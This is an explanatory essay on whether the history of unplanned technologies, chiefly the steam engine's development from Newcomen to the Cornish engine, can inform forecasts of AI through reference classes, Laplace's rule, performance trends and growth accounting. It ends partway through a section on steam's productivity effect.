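# Can the history of unplanned technologies help forecast AI?

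## What unplanned development is and how history could inform a forecast

Unplanned development is technological progress in which people solve the next practical problem and nobody sets the eventual design or main use in advance. The steam engine is the usual example. Thomas Newcomen and other eighteenth-century British inventors wanted to pump water out of flooded mines. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg recounts in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) that for a long time people regarded the engine only as a pump. Textile mills and ironworks could use it for power only after a series of improvements, and railways and steamships came later. Much of this work was tinkering, which means improving something by making small trials and comparing the results, without a theory that predicts them.

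Artificial intelligence (AI) seems to have a similar history. Its builders have often got systems to work before anyone could explain them, and users keep finding applications that the builders did not have in mind. A forecaster may therefore hope to learn about AI from older machines. How much they can learn depends on what they want to know and which machines count as comparable.

Unplanned development still has a direction. The engine builders planned their next improvement, which was usually to raise more water with less coal, but they did not plan railways. In *The Direction of Technological Change*, Rosenberg argues that industrial societies solve only a small fraction of the problems they could solve, and that these come from among those people happen to formulate and actively pursue. In surveys he cites, around 80 percent of research spending went to improving existing products. A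 forecaster can therefore often make a decent guess at the next improvement by looking at what firms pay engineers to work on, but this is little help in predicting the eventual use. Even in the 1830s and 1840s, when railways were already running, people thought of them as feeders for the canals, useful where the terrain ruled out a canal.

### Four things one may want to forecast

Someone who asks what the history of technology implies for AI may have any of four questions in mind:

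- Can a working system come before a theory of it?
- How fast, and how smoothly, does performance rise?
- Which designs and uses win?
- When does the economy change?

A historical case can inform one of these and have no bearing on the others. With the laser, which Rosenberg discusses at length, theory came before the device, the reverse of what happened with the steam engine. Einstein worked out the physics in 1916, about 45 years before engineers turned it into a technology. But as with the steam engine, people failed to foresee important uses of the laser. The patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to file for a patent on it because light had never mattered to telephony. Lasers and optical fibre later transformed telephone transmission. A forecaster who groups both inventions as "unplanned technologies" will therefore find a consistent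 pattern in how their uses emerged, but not in whether theory came first.

Similarly, a technology can perform well without succeeding economically. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged the gas turbine impractical for aircraft because it expected the engine to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with slightly over one pound for a piston engine. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. The committee was wrong about performance, but its error doesn't show whether airlines would make money. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, flew superbly but cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars.

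An error on one of these questions can cause an error on another. In 1949, Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, saw no large market for computers. He was perhaps right about the machines of his day. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, contained 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long. But Watson failed to foresee that computers would improve, and this led to his error about their uses. Howard Aiken, a computer pioneer, is harder to excuse because in 1956, after a decade of improvement, he still wrote that it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine for solving differential equations also suited the billing department of a store.

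Rosenberg uses these stories to argue against the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who held that the first successful introduction of a technology settles the large uncertainties and leaves imitators an easy job. Rosenberg thinks people have focused so much on whether a technology will work that they have neglected the uncertainties that begin once it does. He concedes that his evidence is anecdotal and that he chose his cases from among the most important innovations. The cases show that well-informed people can miss the uses of a technology that works, but they can't show how often this happens because they exclude inventions that went nowhere.

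In economics, *path dependence* means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier, sometimes small, events. Where path dependence is strong, a forecaster trying to predict which of two rival designs will win needs to know who started first and who bought early, as well as the merits of each design.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General-Purpose Technologies*, define a *general-purpose technology* by three properties: it spreads to many sectors (pervasiveness), it has inherent potential for technical improvement, and it has "innovational complementarities", which means that progress in the technology and invention in the sectors that use it make each other more worthwhile. Their examples are the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors. *AI and the Economy* (2026) holds that AI has all three properties.

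*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology among users after it first works. It is easily confused with the time a technology takes to reach the market. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) puts the lag from breakthrough to product at fourteen years for electricity and six for both computing and AI. This looks like a marked acceleration in reaching the market, but diffusion only starts once a product is on sale. The same paper notes that firms' adoption of AI trails individual workers' use of it, as happened with electricity and the personal computer.

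### Reference classes and a worked example

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to supply a base rate, which is the share of those cases in which the event occurred. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of a great many similar drivers. A forecaster of AI has only a handful of technologies to draw on, and has to decide how much weight to give so few cases.

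Suppose the question is whether AI will be slow to raise productivity. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an essay in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, describes steam power, electricity and information technology as general-purpose technologies whose full benefits had to wait for a broad reorganisation of work. Count that as three slow cases out of three. The raw share is 100 percent, which would leave no room for an exception and is plainly too confident. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary case on each side. With $s$ slow cases out of $n$:

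$$P(\text{next one is slow}) = \frac{s+1}{n+2} = \frac{3+1}{3+2} = 80\%$$

*Laplace's Rule of Succession* sets out the two assumptions behind the rule. The first is that every general-purpose technology has the same unknown probability $p$ of being slow. The second is that, before looking at any case, the forecaster regards every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Three slow cases in a row have probability $p^3$. Rescaling so that the total is 1 gives a density of $4p^3$, with an average $p$ of 4/5.

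The same density shows how uncertain the 80 percent figure is. Ninety percent of the probability lies between $p = 0.47$ and $p = 0.99$, and there is a 1 in 16 chance that fewer than half of all such technologies are slow. With only three cases, the true share could plausibly be almost anywhere from about half to practically all.

Even this estimate depends on the starting probability. Laplace's rule gives 50 percent before any evidence, and that assumption counts as two imaginary cases alongside the three real ones in the final 80 percent. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends choosing the starting probability from other reference classes or from common sense. With the same weight on the starting probability, someone who began at 20 percent would end at 68 percent after the three slow technologies, and someone who began at 90 percent would end at 96 percent. The philosopher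 of science John Norton warns more generally that a result may be merely an artefact of an inductive method that does not suit the problem. One of his early examples is Laplace's own use of the rule in 1814 to analyse whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

The choice of class matters at least as much. *AI and the Economy* lists five general-purpose technologies: the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the Internet. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), part of a US government report on science and engineering, lists seven: steam engines, the factory system, electricity, chemical engineering, semiconductors, digital technology and the Internet. The verdicts on the added cases in the table below are assumptions, included only to show how much the answer changes.

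| Reference class | Slow cases | Chance that the next one is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, electricity, information technology | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| The same three, with "slow" defined so strictly that information technology fails to qualify | 2 of 3 | 60% |
| Five technologies, all slow | 5 of 5 | 86% |
| Five technologies, with internal combustion and the Internet quick | 3 of 5 | 57% |
| Seven technologies, all slow | 7 of 7 | 89% |
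| Seven technologies, with only steam, electricity and digital technology slow | 3 of 7 | 44% |

The seven-item list also counts semiconductors, digital technology and the Internet separately, where Kishtainy has a single entry for information technology. The same episode can thus be counted once or three times. Similarly, when the data cover a stretch of time, a forecaster can get different answers by counting years or days as trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, proposes a formula that avoids this choice. After $S$ occurrences in $T$ years, the chance of none in the next $t$ years is $(1+t/T)^{-(S+1)}$. If a forecaster counts 70 years of AI research without a machine of human-level ability, the chance of another ten without one is 87.5 percent. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which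 Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, likewise assumes that we know almost nothing about how AI develops. That assumption gives a reasonable first guess, but anybody who has watched the field would do better to revise it using what they know.

There are two more reasons not to rely heavily on the three cases. First, they are not independent, since steam engines drove early electrical generators and computers run on electricity. Second, Laplace's rule counts the cases but ignores their order. Kishtainy reports that information technology brought benefits faster than steam had, and thinks AI will probably be faster than the earlier technologies. That forecast uses the trend across the cases, but a trend through three points is no more reliable than a base rate from three.

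Philosophers call the general difficulty the reference class problem, in which the probability of an event depends on how one classifies it. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argues that the problem affects people who define probability as a frequency, and that versions of it also arise under the other main interpretations, including the one that treats a probability as a personal degree of belief. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) distinguish the problem for a single probability from the problem of predicting many at once. The question about AI concerns a single probability, with one outcome to check at the end.

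*Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, advises using the simplest reference class available or averaging over many ways of building one. But the result can depend heavily on which type of average is used. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) estimated what share of resources a newly superintelligent species would control, using proxies such as the share of the Earth's land that humans use or modify. The estimates ranged from less than one in ten billion to 50 percent. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 5.99 percent, about 400 times their weighted geometric mean of 0.0141 percent.

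Some writers reject this kind of forecast or the choice of reference class. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that past observations can't be used to estimate extinction risk because no suitable reference class exists. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) proposes language as the better comparison for AI, and expects AI to spread faster because digital networks carry it into nearly all industries at once. A reference class is easier to find for productivity than for extinction, since earlier technologies also had to spread through firms. The 80 percent figure is best read as a rough statement that delay is likely but an exception would not be very surprising.

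### Disputes about AI as disputes about technological change

If the answer depends mainly on the class, people who look at the same AI systems can disagree for reasons that have little to do with those systems. Fisher and Severini (2025) make a strong version of this claim in *Making AI Inevitable*. They study the dispute over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses humans across a range of tasks, will transform society, leaving aside whether the change would be good or bad. They argue that prominent debates about this are best understood as philosophical disagreements over the history and future of technological change.

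People in this debate can be divided into transformationalists and skeptics, each with a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists hold that a radical transformation is inevitable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, grants that each technology levels off in an S-curve but argues that successive curves add up to endless exponential growth. Weak transformationalists think the transformation is likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes it conditional on current trends continuing and superintelligence being technically feasible. Weak skeptics also fit curves to long stretches of history but reach different conclusions. Strong skeptics doubt that long-range forecasts of technology mean much, and the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

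Neither side's curves have predicted well. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a weak skeptic, fitted an S-curve in which internet use leveled off at around 72 percent. In the United States it is now about 92 percent.

Fisher and Severini say the camps disagree on three questions. The first is whether non-biological intelligence is possible, and whether we could tell if we had built it. The second is over what time frame it makes sense to predict technology. The third is whether innovation will grow exponentially, hold steady or stagnate. In their three scenarios for innovation, new ideas arrive faster than the bottlenecks that slow progress (singularity), keep pace with them (steady state) or fall behind (stagnation). They think science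 cannot prove an answer to any of the three questions, and they place the heavier burden on the transformationalists, who need a favourable answer to all of them.

The claim seems right about the very long run but overstated for shorter periods. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which traces disputes over AI risk to their roots, found a pair of opinions on jobs that differed as much over values as over mechanisms, and describes such a pair as rare in its corpus. Evidence can in principle settle a dispute over mechanisms, though it may take decades to arrive. The transformationalists also seem to have less to prove when their forecast has a date. Someone can expect AI to raise productivity sharply within fifteen years, based on existing systems, without holding a view about growth over centuries. Acemoglu's ten-year estimate is the same kind of forecast but predicts a smaller gain, and data on output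 will eventually favour one or the other.

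## How the steam engine was improved before anyone had a theory of it

The history of the steam engine is most useful for two of the four questions: whether a working system can come before a theory of it, and how fast performance rises. The earliest engine builders were trying to apply recent discoveries about air pressure, but they and their successors improved the engine for almost 140 years without a theory of how heat turns into work. Historians have often said that practical men built the engine first and scientists explained it later, but Nuvolari (2004), in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, thinks this fits only the first half of the nineteenth century.

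### Air pressure and the first engines

In the seventeenth century Torricelli, Pascal, Boyle and others worked out that the atmosphere presses on everything beneath it with a force of about 15 pounds per square inch. So if someone made a vacuum under a piston, the atmosphere would push the piston down. In 1690 Denis Papin, Boyle's former laboratory assistant, published a way to do this. He boiled a little water in a cylinder, and the steam pushed up a piston, which a catch held in place. As the cylinder cooled, the steam condensed and left a vacuum. When Papin released the catch, the atmosphere drove the piston down and lifted a weight. The device could not repeat the stroke by itself, so it was no use as an engine.

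British mine owners needed better pumps because flooding kept them from reaching deep ore and coal. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 that had no piston. Steam from a boiler entered an iron vessel full of water and forced the water up a pipe. The operator then poured cold water over the vessel, which condensed the steam inside, and the atmosphere pushed more water up from below. Suction could raise water only 20 to 30 feet, and the steam could push it about as far again. Going higher needed more pressure than the boilers of the day could safely hold. Savery's pump was therefore of little use in deep mines, though it supplied water to large houses, fountains and water wheels.

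In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, built an engine that could pump water from deep mines. He went back to Papin's piston but made the steam in a separate boiler. The piston hung from one end of a rocking beam and the mine's pump rods from the other. The weight of the rods pulled the piston up while steam filled the cylinder below it. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down and raised the rods. Because the steam was only at atmospheric pressure, the engine was safe, and local craftsmen could build most of it.

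The science of air pressure was enough to predict the engine's power. A piston 36 inches across has an area of about 1,018 square inches, so the atmosphere pushes on it with about 15,000 pounds of force. Newcomen estimated that friction and an imperfect vacuum reduced this force by a quarter to a third. In 1721 Henry Beighton published a table of the cylinder sizes needed to pump a given quantity of water from a given depth. The table came into general use.

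Nobody could calculate how large a steam engine's boiler, valves and pipes should be for a larger cylinder. Engineers found these proportions by tinkering, and between 1710 and 1740 they enlarged the cylinder in very small steps. Mårten Triewald, a Swede who had built several engines in north-east England, tried to increase the size faster. In 1728 he installed an engine with a 36-inch cylinder, a size then almost unprecedented, at the Dannemora mines in Sweden. It ran, but its badly matched parts kept breaking down, and the mine dismantled it in 1734.

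### Smeaton's tests and Watt's condenser

Newcomen's engine burned a lot of coal because the cold jet chilled the cylinder on every stroke and the next charge of steam had to heat it again. This hardly mattered at a coal mine, but it mattered a lot at the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, in the far south-west of England, where coal came by sea from Wales. Engineers came to measure fuel economy by an engine's *duty*, the number of pounds of water it raised one foot per bushel of coal.

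John Smeaton, a civil engineer, set out to improve duty by experiment. In 1769 he surveyed the engines around Newcastle, where the average duty was 5.59 million. He then built an experimental engine at his house and changed one part at a time. He used the results to draw up a table of the best proportions for each size of engine. The engine he built in 1772 used no new principle, but its duty was 9.45 million, about 70 percent above the Newcastle average.

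James Watt, who made scientific instruments at Glasgow University, also began by adjusting Newcomen's design. While repairing a model engine, he tried a wooden cylinder, which would lose less heat, and injected only enough cold water to condense the steam. The engine saved fuel but lost power, because some of the water boiled in the hot cylinder and the new steam spoiled the vacuum. Watt saw that he needed a hot cylinder to save fuel and a cold one to get full power. In 1765 he solved this problem by letting the steam rush into a second vessel, the separate condenser, and condense there, so the cylinder could stay hot. Smeaton's method could not have led to this, because a Newcomen engine has no separate condenser to adjust.

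Science helped Watt understand his difficulty. William Cullen, a Glasgow chemist, had published the finding that water boils at a lower temperature at lower pressure, and Watt knew of it before his own experiments. The influence of Joseph Black, another Glasgow professor and a friend of Watt's, is more disputed. Black had discovered latent heat, the heat that water absorbs as it turns to steam without getting hotter. Latent heat explains why a small amount of steam can heat a large amount of cold water, and some of Watt's contemporaries credited Black with the idea behind the condenser. Watt denied that the theory had suggested the condenser to him, though he said he had learned a good deal from Black about how to reason and experiment.

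Watt patented the condenser in 1769, but his first full-scale engines did not run until 1776. They needed more accurate cylinders than Newcomen's because steam now pushed the piston from above and could leak past it. John Wilkinson made these cylinders with his boring machine of 1774. Watt's early engines had a duty of 18 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal, and his established design reached 26 million.

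In the early 1780s Watt's partner, the Birmingham manufacturer Matthew Boulton, was looking for customers beyond the mines. He told Watt that there was "no other Cornwall to be found" and that they should make engines to drive mills. Factories had already been using steam indirectly for decades, by pumping water onto a water wheel. Watt developed an engine that turned a shaft, and by 1800 this type made up 62 percent of the 496 engines that he and Boulton had built. The move from pumping to factory work therefore surprised people in the trade less than we might assume.

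### High pressure and the Cornish engine

Watt kept the steam in his engines close to atmospheric pressure because he feared that exploding boilers would turn the public against steam. Around 1800 Richard Trevithick, a Cornish engineer, built an engine that used steam at about 25 pounds per square inch and then released it into the air. It had no condenser and no beam, so it was small and cheap. It burned about 25 percent more coal than a Watt engine, so its duty was lower, but locomotives needed a compact engine.

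In 1812 Trevithick combined high pressure with Watt's condenser in a pumping engine at the Wheal Prosper mine, and this became the standard Cornish engine. Its boiler held the fire in a tube running through the water, and later boilers of this kind commonly worked at 40 pounds per square inch. The engine repeated the following cycle:

1. High-pressure steam enters above the piston and drives it down, lifting the heavy pump rods.
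2. The inlet valve closes early, sometimes after only a tenth of the stroke, and the trapped steam finishes the stroke by expanding.
3. Another valve opens and lets the steam pass from above the piston to below it. The weight of the rods slowly pulls the piston back up and forces water out of the mine.
4. On the next stroke the used steam goes to the condenser while fresh steam enters above.

Closing the valve early saves fuel because the engine goes on getting work out of steam it has already paid for. Suppose that the valve admits a volume $V$ of steam at pressure $P$, that the steam then expands to $r$ times that volume, and that its pressure falls in proportion. If there is a perfect vacuum on the other side of the piston, the work is

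$$W = PV(1 + \ln r)$$

With no expansion, $r = 1$ and the work is $PV$. Closing the valve after a third of the stroke gives 2.1 times as much work from the same steam, and closing it after a tenth gives 3.3 times as much. Low-pressure engines could gain little from this, because steam that starts at 15 pounds per square inch and expands tenfold ends at 1.5, which is hardly enough to push the piston.

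Trevithick's main rival, Arthur Woolf, used compounding, which means expanding the steam in two stages, first in a small cylinder and then in a large one. In 1825 a Cornish mine installed one engine of each kind to compare them, and both had a duty of about 42 million. Cornish mines then dropped Woolf's design because it cost more to build and maintain. Compounding saves fuel only above roughly 60 to 70 pounds per square inch, and no Cornish engine is known to have worked above 60. From the 1850s, compounding became the norm in steamships, which used higher pressures. The Cornish engineers chose sensibly for the pressures they used, but their trial did not show which design would prevail later.

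### How fast duty rose

The figures below come from Nuvolari's thesis and from Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*. The last column is a conversion into a more familiar measure, the coal needed to produce one horsepower for an hour. Watt defined a horsepower as 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, which is 1.98 million an hour. With a bushel of 84 pounds and a duty of $D$ million,

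$$\text{pounds of coal per horsepower-hour} = \frac{84 \times 1.98}{D} \approx \frac{166}{D}$$

| Date | Engine | Duty (millions) | Pounds of coal per horsepower-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1769 | Average Newcomen engine in Smeaton's survey | 5.59 | 29.8 |
| 1772 | Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine | 9.45 | 17.6 |
| From 1776 | Watt's early engines | 18 | 9.2 |
| Later | Watt's established design | 26 | 6.4 |
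| 1792 | Best of two Watt engines tested in Cornwall | 35 | 4.8 |
| 1821 | Best Cornish engines | 47 | 3.5 |
| 1844 | Best Cornish engines | over 100 | under 1.7 |

Between 1772 and 1844 the best duty rose by a factor of at least 10.6. That is 3.4 doublings in 72 years, or one about every 21 years:

$$\frac{72}{\log_2(100/9.45)} \approx 21$$

Some of this gain may come from the unit. A bushel of the Newcastle coal that Smeaton used weighed 84 pounds, but a bushel of Welsh coal in Cornwall weighed 94. Correcting for the difference brings 100 million down to about 89 million and lengthens the doubling time to 22 years.

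The rate of improvement also varied widely around the average. In the twenty years to 1792 the best duty nearly quadrupled. Over the next 29 years it rose by only a third. It then more than doubled by 1844, with much of the gain coming in a short burst in the late 1820s, when Samuel Grose insulated his engines against heat loss and reached a duty of first 60 and then 80 million. Ordinary engines improved more slowly than the best ones. The Cornish average rose from 28 million in 1821 to a little over 50 million in 1844, a doubling time of about 27 years.

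### Watt's patent and collective invention

Watt's patent may be one reason progress was slow around 1800. Parliament had extended it in 1775, so it ran for 31 years. It covered any engine with a separate condenser and any in which steam, instead of the atmosphere, pushed the piston. Boulton and Watt charged a mine a third of the money it saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine. In 1779 the average Newcomen engine in Cornwall had a duty of 7.1 million. A mine that replaced one with a Watt engine of 18 million would have cut its coal bill by about 60 percent and owed Boulton and Watt about 20 percent of the old bill. Mine owners accepted these terms at first but came to resent them, and some bought engines that infringed the patent. The courts upheld it in 1799, a year before it expired.

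Nuvolari calls Watt's patent "highly detrimental" to innovation in steam engines. His main example is Jonathan Hornblower, who patented a compound engine in 1781 and could not make full use of it without Watt's condenser. Historians disagree about the effect of British patents in general. H. I. Dutton argues that the prospect of a patent drew people and money into invention. Christine MacLeod thinks the overall effect is very hard to judge, because so many inventors worked without patents.

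The evidence on Watt's patent is also mixed. Hornblower's finished engine did about as well as a good Watt engine, so blocking it made little difference to the performance of the mines' engines at the time. The long-run loss could have been larger, since around 1785 Hornblower was discussing the use of high-pressure steam, which Watt opposed. But the patent doesn't seem to have been the only obstacle, because duty didn't jump when it expired in 1800. The mine owners, now free of royalties, let their engines deteriorate. In 1811 three pumping engines at the Dolcoath mine had duties of 13, 8 and 8 million, far below what Watt's engines had achieved in Cornwall twenty years before.

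That year a group of mine managers started a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, named after its first compiler, Joel Lean. It listed each engine's design, working conditions and duty, so that everyone could see which engines did best and who was responsible for them. By 1827 the duty of the three Dolcoath engines had risen to between about 30 and 45 million. The mine's coal bill fell from £11,179 in 1811 to £4,592 in 1823, though coal was also slightly cheaper by then.

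The economist Robert Allen calls this *collective invention*, in which rival firms openly share designs and performance figures and improve on one another's work. He first described it among the ironmasters of Cleveland, in northern England. Rivals have no obvious reason to do this, and Nuvolari explains it by conditions in Cornwall. Each mine was usually divided into 64 shares, and investors often held shares in several mines. They gained when engines improved across the district, even if the improvement began at somebody else's mine. Engineers worked for the mines on separate commissions and did not manufacture the engines. A high published duty advertised their skill and helped them get the next job.

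Sharing was also especially valuable for these engines because their duty depended on the boiler, the steam pressure, the valves and the pumps, and nobody could calculate how these would work together. The engines ran day and night, and some faults showed up only after long use. With the *Reporter*, an engineer could learn from dozens of engines besides his own.

Cornish engineers took out few patents. Nuvolari counts 14 among the 873 British patents for steam engines between 1750 and 1852, or 1.6 percent, although Cornwall led the country in steam engineering for much of that time. In his later count, in the thesis, which goes back to 1698, the Cornish share falls from 9.4 percent up to 1812 to 0.9 percent afterwards. The share fell largely because steam patents multiplied elsewhere, while the Cornish total was 12 before and 9 after. The histories of particular inventions are better evidence.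 Grose did not patent his insulation, though a friend advised him to. Most mine owners waited for Woolf's patent on his compound engine to expire in 1818 before installing one. In the early 1840s an engine patented by James Sims had the second-best duty in the *Reporter*, and other mines still avoided the design.

The overall rise in the published figures seems real, though individual records may be too high. Engineers had a motive to exaggerate, and one of them, William West, later moved all his engines to a competing report because he distrusted Lean's. The historian Bridget Howard suspects that the *Reporter* began as a way to promote Woolf's engines. Nuvolari replies that if Woolf could have fixed the figures, he would surely have done so in the trial of 1825, where a tie ended the use of his design in Cornwall. When Lean's two sons began to publish separate reports in 1827, the duties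 of the engines that switched reporters stayed much the same. Independent experts also checked disputed engines in public trials.

It is harder to say how much of the rise came from sharing. The *Reporter* appeared at almost the same time as Trevithick's and Woolf's high-pressure engines, and Cornish mining was expanding, so engineers had many new engines to experiment on. High pressure probably made the rise possible, and the *Reporter* probably sped it up. The rest of Britain could have used the same engines, but Watt's low-pressure design remained the usual choice there until at least the late 1840s, partly because coal was cheaper.

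### When the theory came

While Cornish engineers were repeatedly doubling the duty of their engines, most scientists thought heat was an invisible fluid called caloric, which nothing could create or destroy. Engineers pictured the engine as a kind of water wheel, with steam pressure in place of falling water. If that were right, a large amount of steam at low pressure should work as well as a small amount at high pressure.

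Measurement seemed to support the caloric theory. George Lee, a mill owner near Manchester, compared the heat that a Watt engine received from its boiler with the heat that reached its condenser. He found them nearly equal, which suggested that heat passed through the engine undiminished. The engine was actually turning about 2.5 percent of the heat into work, but Lee's methods were too crude to detect so small a loss.

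In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first analysis of the engine in terms of temperature. He imagined an ideal engine that took in heat at a high temperature and gave it out at a low one, and concluded that no engine working between the same two temperatures could do better. In modern terms, the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

$$1 - \frac{T_0}{T_1}$$

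where $T_1$ is the temperature of the steam and $T_0$ that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 16 percent. Steam at 40 pounds per square inch above the atmosphere has a temperature of about 140°C, which raises the limit to 24 percent. High pressure therefore helps because high-pressure steam is hotter, provided that the engine lets it expand and cool.

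Carnot had little influence on engineers, who found his ideal engine too abstract. His analysis also assumed that heat was conserved. In the 1840s James Joule showed by experiment that mechanical work turns into heat at a fixed rate, and in 1850 Rudolf Clausius reconciled Carnot's analysis with Joule's result by dropping that assumption and treating heat as a form of energy. William Rankine's manual of 1859 put the new theory into terms that engineers could use. The best Cornish engines had passed 100 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal at least fifteen years before the manual appeared.

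Before then, theory did some harm. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* describes how the engineer G. H. Palmer used the caloric theory in 1838 to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. Cornish engines had been reported to achieve nearly twice that for about a decade. Palmer concluded that the reports must be wrong, because such a duty would break the laws of nature. A year later Robert Armstrong, who defended the engines of the Lancashire cotton mills, called the Cornish figures "gross exaggerations". But a London waterworks had bought a Cornish engine in 1838, and the engineer Thomas Wicksteed measured its duty at about 91 million, compared with 40 million for a Boulton and Watt engine.

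The correct theory was more useful, but it did not replace tinkering. John Elder, a close associate of Rankine, brought compounding into steamships in the early 1850s, and the theory helped explain why it worked. Steam that expands fully in one cylinder cools and chills the metal, so the next charge of steam wastes heat warming it again. Compounding reduces this waste by splitting the expansion between two cylinders. However, the exchange of heat between steam and metal was too complicated to calculate. As late as 1910, a leading textbook told designers to settle questions of speed, pressure and compounding mainly by experiment.

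### What observers could have forecast in 1712, 1776 and 1811

Someone who saw Newcomen's engine in 1712 could have made a good forecast of its power. Power depended on the area of the piston, so engines would grow until founders could no longer cast, bore and transport the cylinders. That person could also have expected coal mines to adopt the engine first. But nothing known about air pressure showed how little coal an engine could run on, so nobody could have foreseen that the best engines would eventually use about a twentieth as much as Newcomen's.

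By 1776 the price of coal made Cornwall an obvious market for Watt's engine, but forecasting the engine's later performance was much harder. Watt thought he had found the perfect design, which would use a single cylinder of steam at atmospheric pressure for each stroke and condense it in a perfect vacuum. A pound of such steam fills about 27 cubic feet and would do about 57,000 foot-pounds of work. If each pound of coal boils nine pounds of water, a bushel of coal would give a duty of about 43 million foot-pounds, close to Palmer's later ceiling. The calculation is correct for the engine Watt had in mind, but Cornish engineers exceeded that duty by raising the pressure and letting the steam expand.

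Extrapolating from the 1770s would instead have produced a forecast that was far too high. Duty doubled in a little over four years between Smeaton's engine of 1772 and Watt's early engines of 1776. At that rate, it would have reached about 5 billion by 1811. By a rule of thumb that Nuvolari quotes, an engine that turned all the energy in its coal into work would have a duty of only about 670 million. Nobody in 1776 could have raised this objection, because Joule had not yet measured how much work a given amount of heat is equivalent to.

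In **1811** an observer could have seen that ordinary Cornish engines were far worse than the best of Watt's, and that publishing their performance would probably narrow the gap. Whether the record itself would rise was another matter. Suppose that the best duty was still the 35 million of 1792. The forecast for 1844 then depends on which stretch of history one extends:

| Period extended | Doubling time | Forecast for 1844 |
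|---|---|---|
| 1792 to 1811 | none, since duty was flat | 35 million |
| 1772 to 1811 | about 21 years | about 106 million |
| 1772 to 1792 | about 11 years | about 300 million |

The middle forecast was almost exactly right, but an observer in 1811 had no strong reason to prefer it. The trend also didn't show that high pressure would produce the gains, or that Trevithick's small, inefficient engine would matter more for transport than any of the record holders.

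The same method soon stopped working. In 1844, a forecaster with 72 years of data showing that duty doubled every 21 years would have expected it to reach 200 million by 1865. But improvements to Cornish engines brought diminishing returns after about 1846, and the engines' average duty began to fall when the mines went into recession in the following decade.

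## Why steam, electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity

In the 1840s, the best Cornish engines passed a duty of 100 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal, but steam was only beginning to have a noticeable effect on British output. Electricity and computers also worked well for years before economists could find their effects in the productivity figures. These delays bear on the last of the four questions, which is when the economy changes. Economic historians broadly agree that the delays happened, but disagree about how long a delay is normal and what causes it.

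### How economists measure a technology's effect

*Growth accounting* is a method that divides economic growth among capital, labour and *total factor productivity*. The last of these is whatever output growth remains after one has counted the growth in capital and labour. If $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $A$ is total factor productivity, then

$$\frac{\Delta Y}{Y} = s_K\frac{\Delta K}{K} + s_L\frac{\Delta L}{L} + \frac{\Delta A}{A}$$

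The weights $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the shares of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. The method assumes competitive markets, in which firms pay for each input roughly what it adds to output. In Britain between 1831 and 1873, for example, capital grew by about 2.25 percent a year and labour by 1.25 percent. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, capital contributed 0.9 percentage points of annual growth and labour 0.75. Output grew by 2.4 percent a year, so the remaining 0.75 points are attributed to total factor productivity. The same calculation for 1780 to 1831, the classic years of the industrial revolution, attributes only 0.3 points to total factor productivity.

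The economic historian Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used a more detailed version of this method to estimate how much of this growth came from steam. A new technology can raise output per worker because each worker has more of the new equipment, which economists call capital deepening, or because the equipment itself gets cheaper or better. Crafts estimated both effects for stationary engines in mines and factories and for railways, and added them up.

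His calculation for stationary engines between 1870 and 1910 shows how the method works. Horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, and steam engines earned about 2.2 percent of national income, so capital deepening contributed $0.022 \times 3.9 \approx 0.09$ points a year. For the second effect Crafts used the annual cost of running one horsepower, including coal, labour, interest and wear. In constant prices it fell from £7.9 to £4.0. If the prices of coal and labour hold steady and power still gets cheaper, engine owners must be getting more from the same inputs, so the fall in cost measures total factor productivity. By 1907 British industry had 9.659 million steam horsepower, which gives a saving of

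$$(7.9 - 4.0) \times 9.659 \text{ million} \approx £37.67 \text{ million} = 1.84\% \text{ of GDP}$$

Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 percent a year. Together, the two effects added about 0.14 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker, even though the engines' running cost had halved and they supplied nearly all of industry's power by then.

### Steam's small and late contribution

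The table gives Crafts's estimates of how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

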